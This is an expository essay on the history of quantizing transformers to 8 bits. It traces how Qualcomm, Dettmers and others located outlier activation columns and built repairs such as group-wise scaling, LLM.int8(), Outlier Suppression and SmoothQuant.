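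Engineers could quantize early transformers without looking for outliers in fixed columns. In *Efficient 8-Bit Quantization of Transformer Neural Machine Language Translation Model*, Bhandare, Sripathi and colleagues (2019) converted a trained translation model to 8-bit integers for Intel processors. The 8-bit model lost less than 0.5 points of BLEU, the usual score for translation quality. They believed this was the first attempt in industry to quantize a transformer.

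Retraining probably hid the problem in BERT, because an engineer who always retrained would have had no failure to explain. Bondarenko and colleagues point out that earlier quantization methods for BERT-like models all relied on some form of quantization-aware training, in which the model trains with simulated rounding and adapts to it. Papers on those methods either left out post-training quantization, which converts a trained model without retraining it, or treated it as a weak baseline. When the Qualcomm team used quantization-aware training on BERT-base, the model averaged 83.26 on the GLUE benchmark with 8-bit weights and activations, slightly above the original's 83.06.

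The one hint of the outliers was in the results for Q8BERT, an 8-bit version of BERT from 2019, which averaged 80.13 across tasks without retraining and 82.38 with it. But those averages leave out MNLI, an inference task later found to be one of the two that 8-bit rounding damages most.

### From a failed benchmark to a few columns

The Qualcomm team wanted to run language models on devices with little memory and power, preferably without retraining them. They fine-tuned BERT-base on eight GLUE tasks, then rounded all its weights and activations to 8 bits (W8A8). The average score fell from 83.06 to 71.03, even though they chose the best range-setting method for each task.

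The damage varied widely by task. Sentiment classification lost about half a point and paraphrase detection lost nothing. MNLI fell from 84.91 to 50.31. QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, fell from 91.58 to 52.32, little better than chance.

Next they rounded the weights and activations separately. The average was 83.23 with 8-bit weights and full-precision activations, but 70.25 with full-precision weights and 8-bit activations. Rounding the weights therefore did no harm, and rounding the activations caused practically all of the loss.

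To find out which activations were responsible, they rounded everything except one type of activation at a time. They used four of the worst-affected tasks and a simpler way of setting the ranges, which is why the starting scores are lower here.

| Activations left at full precision | MNLI | Sentence similarity (STS-B) |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 84.91 | 89.09 |
| None | 42.67 | 62.64 |
| Input to the softmax | 42.54 | 70.92 |
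| Sum of the embeddings | 46.82 | 67.57 |
| Output of self-attention | 46.57 | 70.47 |
| Output of the softmax | 50.35 | 72.83 |
| Residual sum after the feed-forward block | 82.56 | 81.57 |
| The same sum, in layers 10 and 11 only | 81.24 | 79.40 |

The residual sum is the hidden states after a layer adds its feed-forward block's output. Leaving this sum unquantized restored nearly all of the MNLI score, and doing so in only two of the twelve layers worked almost as well.

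The team plotted the numbers only after that. In layer 11, the output of the feed-forward block had a far wider range than its input, so no single step size could suit both. The most extreme values tended to fall on separator tokens. The team then marked every value more than six standard deviations from the mean in ten input sequences, and these values fell in the same few columns in every sequence.

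Further plots showed the same pattern in every layer of BERT-base and across GLUE tasks, so they inferred that the columns come from the original training rather than from fine-tuning. They also found mismatched ranges in BERT-large, RoBERTa, DistilRoBERTa and MobileBERT.

None of these steps requires a theory of what BERT's parts do. They closely follow a general checklist in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, which Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort had written with three Qualcomm colleagues and published in June 2021. The checklist tells an engineer to:

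1. confirm that the quantized model behaves normally when set to 32 bits;
2. test weights and activations separately;
3. quantize one tensor at a time and leave the rest at 32 bits;
4. plot any tensor that causes a large loss, broken down by channel, token or embedding dimension;
5. fix that tensor, for instance with a custom range or more bits.

The BERT study used the same logic as the third step but reversed it, leaving one type of tensor out instead of putting one in. The checklist covers image networks as well as language models. In the white paper, rounding the image network MobileNetV2 to 8 bits cuts its accuracy from 71.72 to 0.12 percent, largely because the ranges of its weights vary so much between channels. The Qualcomm engineers had seen this, so they had good reason to suspect uneven ranges when BERT's performance also dropped sharply.

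The same paper helps date the discovery. It already reports that the checklist identified a few BERT activation tensors with extreme differences in range. Keeping those tensors at 16 bits gave a GLUE score of 82.43, the same score that Bondarenko and colleagues reported for the equivalent method in September. The main experiments were therefore probably finished by June, about a month after *BERT Busters* appeared. A month is a short time to read a paper, design experiments around it and write them up. But Luo's first version had been public for seven months by then, so the dates alone don't rule out influence.

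### Explaining the outliers with borrowed tools

Bondarenko and colleagues did draw on interpretability research when they asked why the outliers exist. In an appendix, they followed the large values into the next attention layer. They looked at one attention head in layer 11 as it processed one MNLI example, and saw that most tokens attended to the separator tokens.

A head's attention score is a sum over the entries of a query and a key:

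$$q\cdot k = \sum_{c} q_c\,k_c$$

They plotted each term of this sum and found that a few entries largely determined whether a token attended to a separator. They proposed that the feed-forward block causes this by writing large values into a few columns, which produce large entries in the next layer's queries and keys. Those entries would then direct attention to the separator.

To explain the purpose of this behaviour, the Qualcomm team adopted the no-op idea of Clark and colleagues. They made the plots with BertViz, a program for visualizing attention that Jesse Vig published in 2019. The team therefore took both the central idea of their explanation and their plotting tool from people who were trying to understand language models.

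The evidence for the explanation is thin. It comes from one head and one example, and Bondarenko and colleagues didn't remove the outliers to see whether the attention pattern disappeared. Puccetti and colleagues removed them the following year, and in their example the pattern did disappear. Bondarenko and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis. They also guess that large feed-forward layers and long training with no penalty on activation size let the values grow.

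The team considered the explanation important enough to put in the abstract, but didn't use it in the search that located the columns. Papers don't always present work in the order it was done, and someone on the team could have been looking at attention maps from the start. But the white paper's account of BERT mentions the extreme ranges and not the separators, which suggests that the explanation came later.

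### What a missing citation can prove

The September paper cites neither Luo's paper nor *BERT Busters*. A missing citation is only weak evidence that authors didn't know about a work, since they may have forgotten it, overlooked its relevance or found it too late to cite it.

Bondarenko and colleagues do cite an earlier paper from the same line of work, a 2020 study of pruning BERT by Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, in a list of work on making transformers more efficient. Rogers and Rumshisky later co-wrote *BERT Busters*, which also began from pruning. An engineer following that work could easily have come across the later paper.

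Still, the omission is some evidence that the Qualcomm team didn't know about *BERT Busters*, because they had good reasons to cite it. Its results would have strengthened their case that clipping the large values is dangerous. It also identifies the outlier columns in the uncased version of BERT-base, the version they were quantizing. Anyone who had read it could have plotted those columns right away, whereas the September paper reaches them by elimination.

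The team's search method is better evidence of independent discovery than its reference list. They started with an 8-bit BERT that failed on MNLI and followed a checklist that ended in plotting the worst tensor by embedding dimension, which would have led them to the outlier columns even if someone on the team had read Luo.

### Measuring outliers in larger models

BERT-large, the largest model that Bondarenko and colleagues plotted, has a few hundred million parameters. In August 2022, Dettmers and colleagues published measurements of outliers in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their stated aim was to halve the memory a model needs, so that researchers could run one with 175 billion parameters on a single server with consumer GPUs.

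In a blog post from the same month, Dettmers says he took two pitches for the paper to NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, one about cheaper inference and one about strange features that appear in large transformers. He left thinking that quantization research is like printers, which nobody cares about as long as they work.

The study covered ten models that predict the next token: four versions of GPT-2, five models that Meta trained with its fairseq software, and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI. Because the models came from three training frameworks, the outliers were less likely to be the result of a software bug. The researchers measured the inputs to the attention projections and to the first feed-forward layer, whereas the Qualcomm team had traced the damage to the residual sum.

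Their definition of an outlier column also came from quantization. They set the magnitude threshold at 6 because handling every column with values that large at higher precision stopped perplexity from getting worse. They set the other two conditions, the minimum shares of layers and tokens, so that only one column would qualify in their smallest model. Kovaleva and colleagues had looked for unusual LayerNorm parameters, and Luo for the largest and smallest entries in each vector. These differences suggest that each group built its own detector.

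The table gives the results in order of model size. "Typical size" is the median magnitude of the most common outlier. Activations in columns without outliers are usually between −3.5 and 3.5.

| Model | Parameters | Outlier columns | Layers affected | Tokens affected | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 1 | 25% | 6% | 7 |
| fairseq | 125M | 2 | 25% | 22% | 23 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
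| GPT-2 | 762M | 2 | 31% | 16% | 6 |
| fairseq | 1.3B | 4 | 64% | 47% | 21 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 2 | 41% | 35% | 9 |
| fairseq | 2.7B | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 6 | 62% | 28% | 17 |
| fairseq | 6.7B | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 |
| fairseq | 13B | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 |

Dettmers and colleagues describe a sudden shift between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, where the outliers spread to every layer and about three quarters of tokens. The outliers also grow quickly after this shift, and the researchers consider this growth the main reason that ordinary 8-bit methods fail in large models.

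The table shows a large change but doesn't locate it that precisely. The model just below the threshold is GPT-J and the one just above it is a fairseq model, so they differ in training and design as well as size. Within the fairseq family, the change happens somewhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, with no model in between. The trend below that isn't smooth, since the 1.3-billion-parameter model has outliers in more layers and on more tokens than the 2.7-billion one.

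The size of the outliers in the smallest fairseq model also helps explain why plain 8-bit rounding damaged it so much. Its most common outlier has a typical size of 23, larger than in the models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters.

Dettmers and colleagues qualify the threshold themselves. They found that outliers spread suddenly when plotted against model size, but smoothly when plotted against perplexity. The number of outlier columns rises from one in the model with the worst perplexity, 33.5, to seven in the model with the best, 12.5. They concluded that how well a model predicts text matters more than its size alone. Perplexity is also an imperfect basis for comparing models, because it depends partly on how closely a model's training text resembled the test set.

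In 2026, Chen, Tian and colleagues measured large differences between model families, which further weakens the idea of a universal threshold. The figure of 6.7 billion is best read as describing Meta's models from around 2022.

The count of 150,000 outliers per sequence is an estimate rather than a tally. The model with 6.7 billion parameters has 32 layers, the sequences have 2,048 tokens, and the outliers affect about 75 percent of tokens at three places in each layer:

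$$2048 \times 32 \times 0.75 \times 3 \approx 150{,}000$$

This total seems to count one large value per affected token at each place, so the true number is higher if several of the six columns are large for the same token. The six columns matter more to an engineer than the total because they make up only about 0.1 percent of the model's input features.

### Removing the columns

Zeroing the outlier columns badly damaged the models' predictions, as it had in BERT. The researchers also measured the effect on attention by recording the largest share each token gave to any one token, before and after zeroing. They did this one layer at a time and passed the normal values on to the next layer, so that errors couldn't build up.

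On average, the largest share of attention fell from about 40 percent to about 20 percent. Zeroing seven random columns lowered it by at most 0.3 percent. Bondarenko and colleagues had linked outliers to concentrated attention based on one head, and these results support that link with an intervention in ten models.

The effect was also strong in small models. In the smallest GPT-2, zeroing a single column cut the largest share from 45 to 19 percent, while in the 13-billion-parameter model, zeroing seven columns cut it from 37 to 16 percent. Attention seems to depend on outliers long before they become large enough to ruin 8-bit rounding. Scale may mostly change how widespread and large they are.

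The study also found that most outlier columns are one-sided, with values that are always positive or always negative. Absmax rounding covers the same range on both sides of zero, so it wastes about half of its steps on such a column. Zero-point quantization shifts the range to fit the data. At 13 billion parameters, perplexity was 13.94 with zero-point quantization, 19.08 with absmax, and 12.45 without quantization.

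In the blog post, Dettmers also suggests that transformers use outliers to remove unwanted features. His example is a small table in which one column holds values around −50 or −60. If the next layer multiplies that column by a positive weight, the output becomes so negative that softmax turns it into zero, whereas a negative weight preserves the output. A model that keeps its outliers in a fixed column can remove features this way in every layer.

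He warns readers that this part is speculative, and the example shows only that such a switch could work. But it is still interpretive analysis by someone who started out trying to solve a memory problem.

### Whom Dettmers and colleagues cited

The August 2022 version of the paper cites only Bondarenko and colleagues at Qualcomm as prior work on outliers in transformers. It describes existing work on outliers in BERT-like models as limited, and the Qualcomm finding as an observation about a single model, BERT-base. Both descriptions understate the earlier work. The Qualcomm paper plots mismatched ranges in five models, and by August 2022 Luo and colleagues, Kovaleva and colleagues, Timkey and van Schijndel, and Puccetti and colleagues had all published on outliers.

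According to Dettmers, the outliers in models below 6.7 billion parameters are in different columns in some layers, and they line up across all layers only after the shift. But Kovaleva and colleagues had found outliers in the same two columns across the layers of BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters. Both observations can be correct, because BERT has a different training task and normalizes at a different point. Still, the BERT result means that outliers can line up across layers in a model with far fewer than a billion parameters.

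A revised version from November 2022 cites several of the BERT analysis papers, including those by Luo and by Kovaleva and colleagues. The August version already contained the complete 8-bit method and the measurements across model sizes, so the added citations aren't evidence that the BERT papers guided the work.

They don't prove that Dettmers was unaware of those papers earlier either. He worked on language models at the University of Washington and Facebook AI Research and attended the conferences where people discussed BERT, so he was more likely than a chip company's engineers to have heard about the outlier columns. His one early citation on the subject is to work from Qualcomm, whose engineers had found the columns by debugging.

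## What did engineers need to know to repair trained models?

To keep a trained model accurate after 8-bit rounding without further training, engineers mainly needed to know that its outliers sit in a few columns. The best-known repairs, published between 2021 and 2023, all use that fact in some form, and some also need the columns to be the same for every input. Only one uses an explanation of where the outliers come from, and it failed on one of the largest models anyone tried it on.

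### Sorting columns into groups

The crudest repair requires even less knowledge, because an engineer can do it without looking inside the tensor. Bondarenko and colleagues traced BERT-base's failure to the residual sum that follows the feed-forward block, then stored that sum in 16 bits. Accuracy on MNLI, the inference task, rose from 45.60 to 82.20 percent, compared with 84.91 percent for the unquantized model. But 16-bit arithmetic is slower, and some chips can't mix bit widths. The best version of this repair also left 36 of the model's 161 activation quantizers at 16 bits.

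Their other repair, per-embedding-group quantization, keeps every number at 8 bits. Since a separate scale for each of BERT-base's 768 columns would be too slow, the columns share scales in groups. An engineer would:

1. run some sample text through the unquantized model and record each column's range (its largest value minus its smallest);
2. sort the columns by range and cut the sorted list into $K$ groups of equal size;
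3. give each group its own scale $s_g$;
4. reorder the weights to match, once, before the model goes into use.

If the weights share a single scale $b$, the output is

$$Y_{to} \approx b \sum_{g=1}^{K} s_g \sum_{j \in g} X^{\text{int}}_{tj}\, W^{\text{int}}_{jo}$$

The inner sums run in integer arithmetic, and the chip rescales only $K$ times. With six groups, the 128 widest columns share a coarse step and the other 640 have finer ones. The Qualcomm team grouped only the input, output and residual sum of the feed-forward block, and used one scale per tensor everywhere else.

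| Scales in the feed-forward block | MNLI | QNLI | Sentence similarity (STS-B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole tensor | 45.60 | 51.73 | 79.78 |
| 3 groups, unsorted | 76.43 | 80.74 | 85.96 |
| 3 groups, sorted | 80.64 | 91.07 | 87.92 |
| 6 groups, unsorted | 80.51 | 89.82 | 87.26 |
| 6 groups, sorted | 81.25 | 91.07 | 87.92 |
| 768, one per column | 81.00 | 90.68 | 87.92 |
| No quantization | 84.91 | 91.58 | 89.09 |

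Using six sorted groups gave an average score of 82.45 across the eight GLUE tasks, compared with 71.03 for ordinary 8-bit rounding and 83.06 for the original model. The team did not measure speed on a real device.

Sorting is meant to put all the outliers in one group, but that can't be the only reason it helps, because columns 308 and 381, which Kovaleva and colleagues had singled out in this model, fall into the same group even without sorting, whether there are three groups or six. The extra gain presumably comes from the other columns in their group, which after sorting are the next widest ones and so lose the least from a coarse step.

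The method depends on the same columns being wide for every input, because an engineer sorts the columns once, using sample text, and keeps that order for all later inputs. Zhao and colleagues had found no such stability in image networks. An engineer can use the method without knowing why BERT has wide columns.

### Keeping a few columns in 16 bits

LLM.int8() starts with one scale $a_t$ per row of activations and one scale $b_o$ per output channel of the weights, which Dettmers and colleagues call vector-wise quantization. Row scales don't help against outlier columns, and vector-wise quantization gave their 13-billion-parameter model a perplexity of 16.48, compared with 12.45 at full precision.

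But a matrix product is a sum over columns, so an engineer can take a few columns out, multiply them separately and add the result back. Dettmers and colleagues call this mixed-precision decomposition:

$$Y_{to} \approx \underbrace{\sum_{j \in O} X_{tj}\, W_{jo}}_{\text{16-bit}} \;+\; a_t\, b_o \underbrace{\sum_{j \notin O} X^{\text{int}}_{tj}\, W^{\text{int}}_{jo}}_{\text{8-bit}}$$

The set $O$ contains every column with at least one value of magnitude above 6. Models with up to 13 billion parameters had at most seven such columns, so 8-bit arithmetic still handled more than 99.9 percent of the values. The 16-bit part increased memory use by about 0.1 percent.

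| Method | Perplexity, 6.7B | Perplexity, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Vector-wise, absmax | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| Vector-wise, zero-point | 13.38 | 13.47 |
| One scale per row, absmax, with decomposition | 13.25 | 12.46 |
| Vector-wise, absmax, with decomposition (LLM.int8()) | 13.24 | 12.45 |

At 13 billion parameters, taking out the columns accounts for almost all of the recovery (fourth row of the table). Using separate scales for the weights adds only 0.01.

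Zero-point quantization, which suits one-sided columns, recovers about three quarters of the loss at 13 billion parameters, and engineers can use it without knowing that outliers exist. However, GPUs lack the instruction that would make it fast. With the decomposition, zero-point and absmax quantization give the same perplexity, which suggests that the decomposition removes the one-sided columns.

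LLM.int8() relies on a slightly weaker assumption than the Qualcomm method. Since $O$ depends only on the table being multiplied, the equation would still work if the outlier columns changed between inputs. The method would stop being useful if the large values were scattered across columns, because almost every column would then contain one and almost all of the product would run in 16 bits.

LLM.int8() reduced memory use enough for a server with eight 24-gigabyte consumer GPUs to run OPT-175B, when previously it could run nothing larger than OPT-66B. Dettmers and colleagues found that the method also made matrix multiplications about twice as fast, but only when they were as large as those in a 175-billion-parameter model. When Xiao and colleagues timed OPT-13B on batches of four 256-token sequences, LLM.int8() took 237 milliseconds, compared with 153 for the ordinary 16-bit model. Separating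 columns and handling two number formats takes time, so engineers still had a reason to look for a repair that ran entirely in 8 bits.

### Dividing out LayerNorm's scale

*Outlier Suppression*, by Wei and colleagues at Beihang University and the company SenseTime, is the repair that comes closest to using a cause. Its starting point is that LayerNorm's learned scale $\gamma_j$ amplifies BERT's outlier columns. The team therefore removed the scale from LayerNorm, leaving the milder output

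$$X'_{tj} = \frac{x_{tj}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t} + \frac{\beta_j}{\gamma_j}$$

and multiplied the next layer's weights for column $j$ by $\gamma_j$ instead. The shortcut that carries the table past the next block also has to be multiplied by $\gamma_j$. The model computes exactly what it did before, except that the quantizer now sees $X'$. Wei and colleagues call this Gamma Migration.

To check the effect of the migration, they rounded LayerNorm's output to 6 bits and measured its cosine similarity to the unrounded output. Before the migration, the similarity ranged from 93.3 to 98.6 percent across BERT's twelve layers. Afterward, it was at least 98.7 percent in every layer, and rounding the changed weights did hardly any more damage than rounding the originals.

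The second half of the method, Token-Wise Clipping, searches for a range that cuts off harmless outliers. It takes the largest value of each token, tries discarding different small shares of the highest ones, and keeps the share that changes the model's final output least. Gradient descent then adjusts the step size. The search is quick because the most extreme values come from very few tokens. In a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on QNLI, values between 10 and 100 in the feed-forward block came from about 3 percent of tokens, and clipping them to 10 did not reduce accuracy. Clipping further made accuracy drop suddenly from 91.02 to 85.93 percent.

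Clipping recovers more accuracy than the migration does. With RoBERTa at 6 bits, MNLI accuracy was 34.9 percent after plain rounding, 53.5 with the migration alone, 81.1 with clipping alone and 83.4 with both, compared with 87.8 for the unquantized model. On BERT-base at 6 bits, with quantizers in the same places, the combined method averaged 77.3 on GLUE and the Qualcomm team's group-based method averaged 54.1.

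The LayerNorm argument closely resembles what Kovaleva and colleagues had published sixteen months earlier in *BERT Busters*, which located outliers by their unusual LayerNorm parameters. Of these repairs, this is the one most likely to have come directly from interpretability research. But *Outlier Suppression* presents the role of $\gamma$ as the team's own surprising observation. Its introduction cites Luo and two co-authors, alongside the Qualcomm paper, for the fact that outliers gather in a few columns. *BERT Busters* is in the reference list, but the main text never cites it. The references are numbered in order of first mention, and its number places the citation in the appendix. The team therefore knew the paper by the time they finished their own, but nothing shows that they got the idea from it.

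A careful reader of *BERT Busters* might have hesitated to divide by the scale, because outlier column 381 has a large bias in layer 9 but a scale of only 0.26, and dividing by 0.26 makes a column nearly four times larger. Wei and colleagues set the bias aside because its values, up to about 3, looked small next to outputs reaching −60. That is reasonable for column 308, where the scale is large, but it leaves out part of what *BERT Busters* had found.

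The team also suspected that some tokens have more extreme values because they occur so often in the training text, much as Puccetti and colleagues had argued a few months earlier. Acting on this would have meant changing how BERT was trained, which would have been very expensive, so they turned to clipping. Someone repairing a finished model can only act on causes that are still present in it, such as a scale that can be moved somewhere else.

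### Moving the difficulty into the weights

SmoothQuant moves a factor from the activations to the weights, as Gamma Migration does, but chooses the factor by measuring how large each column gets. If $s_j$ is any positive number, dividing column $j$ of the activations by $s_j$ and multiplying the matching weights by $s_j$ leaves the product unchanged:

$$Y = \left(X\,\mathrm{diag}(s)^{-1}\right)\left(\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W\right)$$

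To choose $s_j$, let $A_j$ be the largest magnitude in column $j$ of the activations and $B_j$ the largest among the weights that multiply it. After the change these become $A_j/s_j$ and $B_j s_j$. Their product is still $A_jB_j$, so whatever the activations lose in size, the weights gain. The even split makes the two equal:

$$\frac{A_j}{s_j} = B_j\, s_j \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s_j = \sqrt{\frac{A_j}{B_j}}$$

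Xiao and colleagues generalize this with a migration strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$s_j = \frac{A_j^{\alpha}}{B_j^{1-\alpha}}$$

The new maxima are then $(A_jB_j)^{1-\alpha}$ for the activations and $(A_jB_j)^{\alpha}$ for the weights, and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the even split.

Suppose an outlier column has an activation maximum of 64 and a weight maximum of 1, while in an ordinary column both maximums are 1. At strength 0.5, the outlier column gets a factor of $\sqrt{64/1} = 8$ and the ordinary column a factor of 1. The table shows the result, assuming all activations share one 8-bit scale and all weights share another.

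| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest activation, outlier column | 64 | 8 |
| Largest weight, outlier column | 1 | 8 |
| Largest activation, ordinary column | 1 | 1 |
| Largest weight, ordinary column | 1 | 1 |
| Integer levels for ordinary activations | 5 | 33 |
| Integer levels for ordinary weights | 255 | 33 |

The ordinary activations had only five levels, far too few, while the weights had far more than they needed. Smoothing gives both a tolerable number, but it's easy to overdo. At a strength of 1, every activation column would peak at 1, but the weights for the outlier column would reach 64, moving the original problem to the weights. On OPT-175B, Xiao and colleagues found that strengths between 0.4 and 0.6 preserved accuracy. Other models needed different settings, such as 0.75 for GLM-130B, a Chinese-English model in which about 30 percent of activations count as outliers,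 and 0.85 to 0.9 for the Llama 2 family.

The factors add no computation when the model runs, because an engineer can divide the preceding LayerNorm's parameters by $s_j$ in advance. The engineer must therefore know $s_j$ before any user's text arrives. Xiao and colleagues computed the factors once, from 512 random sentences of training text, and used them for every test. This only works if the large columns are the same for all inputs and stay about equally large from token to token. SmoothQuant therefore depends more on outliers being stable than LLM.int8() does, but it needs no 16-bit columns. On the OPT-13B timing test it took 112 milliseconds, compared with 153 for the 16-bit model. It could also serve OPT-175B on four GPUs instead of eight at a similar or better speed.

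Gamma Migration uses the same algebra with $s_j = \gamma_j$, but $\gamma_j$ accounts only for the enlargement caused by LayerNorm's scale. A column that is large before scaling, or large because of its bias, can stay large after the migration. The measured maximum $A_j$ includes the effects of all these causes, but an engineer can't tell from it which one is responsible.

Engineers had been moving scales around in this way since at least 2019, when Nagel and colleagues at Qualcomm described weight equalization for image networks. They moved factors between the weights of two neighbouring layers. If channel $i$ has range $r_i^{(1)}$ in the first layer's weights and $r_i^{(2)}$ in the second's, the factor that makes the two equal is

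$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{r_i^{(1)}}{r_i^{(2)}}}$$

which is SmoothQuant's even split with a weight range in place of the activation maximum. The trick works across a ReLU, a common function that sets negative numbers to zero, because scaling its input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. Xiao and colleagues cite weight equalization as a method that suppresses outliers in weights and can't deal with those in activations.

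The algebra of smoothing came out of ordinary engineering, and SmoothQuant extended it to activations whose size an engineer can predict. That step took a while. Nagel and Blankevoort, two of the inventors of weight equalization, co-wrote the 2021 BERT study, so the Qualcomm team already had the algebra and knew that the outliers stay in fixed columns, but it proposed quantizing the columns in groups instead.

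### Several repairs on one model

Xiao and colleagues tested the competing methods on OPT-175B, which provides a rough natural experiment on what an engineer needed to know. Besides the repairs above, they included ZeroQuant, which Yao and colleagues published in 2022, about the same time as LLM.int8(). ZeroQuant computes a separate activation scale for each token as the model runs, and gives groups of weights their own scales. It does not treat outlier columns differently from other columns.

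The 16-bit model averaged 66.9 percent over seven benchmarks. The three versions of SmoothQuant, O1 to O3, use the same kinds of activation scale as the three methods that failed, so the two groups can be compared.

| Activation scale | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| One per token, computed at run time | ZeroQuant: 35.8 | SmoothQuant-O1: 66.5 |
| One per tensor, computed at run time | Plain 8-bit: 35.5 | SmoothQuant-O2: 66.4 |
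| One per tensor, fixed in advance | Outlier Suppression: 36.0 | SmoothQuant-O3: 66.8 |

LLM.int8() scored 66.7. The methods in the middle column scored close to chance, and their perplexities on Wikipedia text were above 80,000, compared with 10.99 for the original model and 11.17 for SmoothQuant-O3.

Wei and colleagues knew that outliers occurred in a few columns and that LayerNorm's scale enlarged them, but this knowledge didn't help on this model. The two methods that worked treat each column according to the actual size of its activations.

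The pairing removes one objection, that the failed methods merely used coarser activation scales. ZeroQuant's weight scales were even finer than SmoothQuant's. But the methods also differed in other ways. Outlier Suppression combines migration with clipping, which may have cut off values that OPT-175B depends on. If so, the result is weak evidence against the LayerNorm idea itself. Outlier Suppression was designed for BERT-sized models, and ZeroQuant had been tested only up to 20 billion parameters. SmoothQuant's developers ran the whole comparison and tuned their own migration strength on a sample of text. They tried to help ZeroQuant by leaving the inputs to self-attention in 16 bits, as its developers had done for their 20-billion-parameter model, but it still failed.

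The choice of model matters more than any of this. On BLOOM-176B, an open model of almost the same size, the 16-bit model scored 68.2 percent on four benchmarks, ZeroQuant scored 67.4, and plain 8-bit rounding scored 64.2. An engineer who had worked only with BLOOM might reasonably have concluded that outlier columns needed no special care. On GLM-130B, the score fell from 73.8 to 26.7 percent with ZeroQuant, but only to 63.5 with Outlier Suppression. Treating columns by their measured size was the only approach that worked on all three models, though it was necessary for some large models and close to optional for others.

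### Whose analysis was critical?

Dettmers and colleagues write that the insights from their analysis of outliers were "critical to developing mixed-precision decomposition". They are referring to their own measurements, which were interpretive analysis done for an engineering purpose, so the quotation is weaker support for interpretability research than it might suggest on its own.

The method uses only part of their analysis. The decomposition relies on the finding that the large values fill very few columns, and their zeroing experiment gives a reason to keep those columns at high precision instead of dropping them. The equation doesn't use their findings about attention or about how outliers spread as models grow. They took the threshold of 6 from tests of the repair and then used it in the analysis.

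*BERT Busters* had already reported both useful findings for smaller models. If Dettmers and colleagues had started from that paper, they could have saved some time, but they would still have had to check models a hundred times larger.

SmoothQuant's sources are easier to trace. On outliers in transformers, Xiao and colleagues cite LLM.int8(), the Qualcomm paper and *Outlier Suppression*. They cite none of the BERT analysis papers, even in a revised version that cites models from 2024. They take from LLM.int8() the point that outliers matter for accuracy, and from the Qualcomm paper the point that per-channel scales would preserve it. To show that outliers stay in fixed channels, they use their own plot of one layer in OPT-13B, where a few channels exceed 70 for every token.

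SmoothQuant may still have drawn indirectly on Luo's work, since *Outlier Suppression* cites that work and SmoothQuant adopts its method of putting an extra scale on the shortcut around a block from *Outlier Suppression*. But that method is unrelated to Luo's findings, and the Qualcomm paper had independently reported the one relevant fact, that outliers stay in a few columns. The documents therefore show that engineers used interpretive analysis at every step, and that they or other engineers had done nearly all of it.

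### Smoothing in late 2026

Engineers were still using SmoothQuant in late 2026, on hardware that handles outliers much better than the chips of 2022. *VR-SparseQuant* (Khaki, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to run models with 4-bit weights and activations on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin GPUs. Each block of 32 activations has its own scale, but at 4 bits an outlier can still reduce the precision of the other values in its block. The method therefore smooths the activations first, using SmoothQuant's formula with a default strength of 0.5, the same value that suited OPT-175B.

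Their own contribution, applied after the smoothing, is to represent each block as the sum of two sparse sets of 4-bit numbers with different step sizes, so that the second set can correct the worst rounding errors of the first. On NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, perplexity rose from 5.33 to 6.85 with plain 4-bit rounding and to 5.57 with the new method. We can't tell from this comparison how much smoothing contributes, because the plain version appears to leave it out.

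Song Han of MIT co-wrote both papers, so this isn't independent adoption either. But it shows that one of SmoothQuant's inventors still thought column sizes were worth measuring in advance four years later, even though other 4-bit methods make this unnecessary by rotating the table so that no column stands out.

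## Can quantization succeed without knowing where the outliers are?

Engineers can quantize a transformer to 8 bits without knowing where the outliers are. Methods that have worked without identifying any outlier columns include retraining the model to tolerate rounding, leaving the activations in 16 bits, rotating the activations before rounding them, and giving each small block of numbers its own scale. At 4 bits, knowing how large each column gets still helps on some models. These methods suggest what engineers could have achieved if nobody had analysed the outliers, although several of the inventors had already read about outliers.

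### Retraining the model to tolerate rounding

Engineers at Intel had a usable 8-bit BERT in October 2019, a year before Luo described the outlier columns. Zafrir, Boudoukh and colleagues (2019), in *Q8BERT*, used quantization-aware training while fine-tuning BERT on each task. The rounding that the model simulates during training is flat almost everywhere, so its true derivative is zero and the model would learn nothing. The standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, treats the derivative as 1:

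$$\hat{x} = \Delta\,\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial x} \approx 1$$

The retrained models lost less than 1 percent of their original score in ten of eleven combinations of model and task, and 1.3 percent in the eleventh. Without retraining, 8-bit rounding lowered scores by up to 9.5 percent.

Zafrir and colleagues never mention outliers, but one of their design choices may have avoided the worst of the problem. Their model, Q8BERT, rounded the embeddings and the inputs to matrix multiplications but kept LayerNorm in 32 bits. LayerNorm's input in BERT is the residual sum, and Bondarenko and colleagues later traced the failure of their own 8-bit model to that tensor. Even without retraining, Q8BERT scored 89.34 on the QNLI task, while Bondarenko and colleagues' model, which also rounded the residual sum, scored 52.32. The two teams also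 set their activation scales differently, so the residual sum may not explain the whole gap.

Retraining also worked when the Qualcomm team rounded everything and used one scale per tensor. MNLI accuracy recovered to 83.74 percent, about a point below the original, with no special treatment for any column. We can't tell from the scores whether the outlier columns shrank or the rest of the model adapted to a coarse rounding step, but an engineer can use this method without knowing which.

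Bondarenko and colleagues list the drawbacks of retraining: longer training, the need for labelled data, and a search for good training settings, which they repeated for every task. These are tolerable for a model with 110 million parameters that will be fine-tuned anyway. But Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) point out in *GPTQ* that models of GPT-3's size take tens to hundreds of GPU-years to train. GPT-3's 175 billion weights fill 326 gigabytes in 16 bits, and retraining also needs room for gradients and optimizer statistics. A general-purpose model also has no single task to retrain on, so the engineer has to find data that covers everything the model can do.

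### Leaving the activations in 16 bits

Frantar and colleagues avoided both retraining and activation outliers by quantizing only the weights. Their method, GPTQ, looks for rounded weights $\hat{W}$ that change a layer's output as little as possible on some sample text:

$$\min_{\hat{W}} \; \lVert XW - X\hat{W} \rVert^2$$

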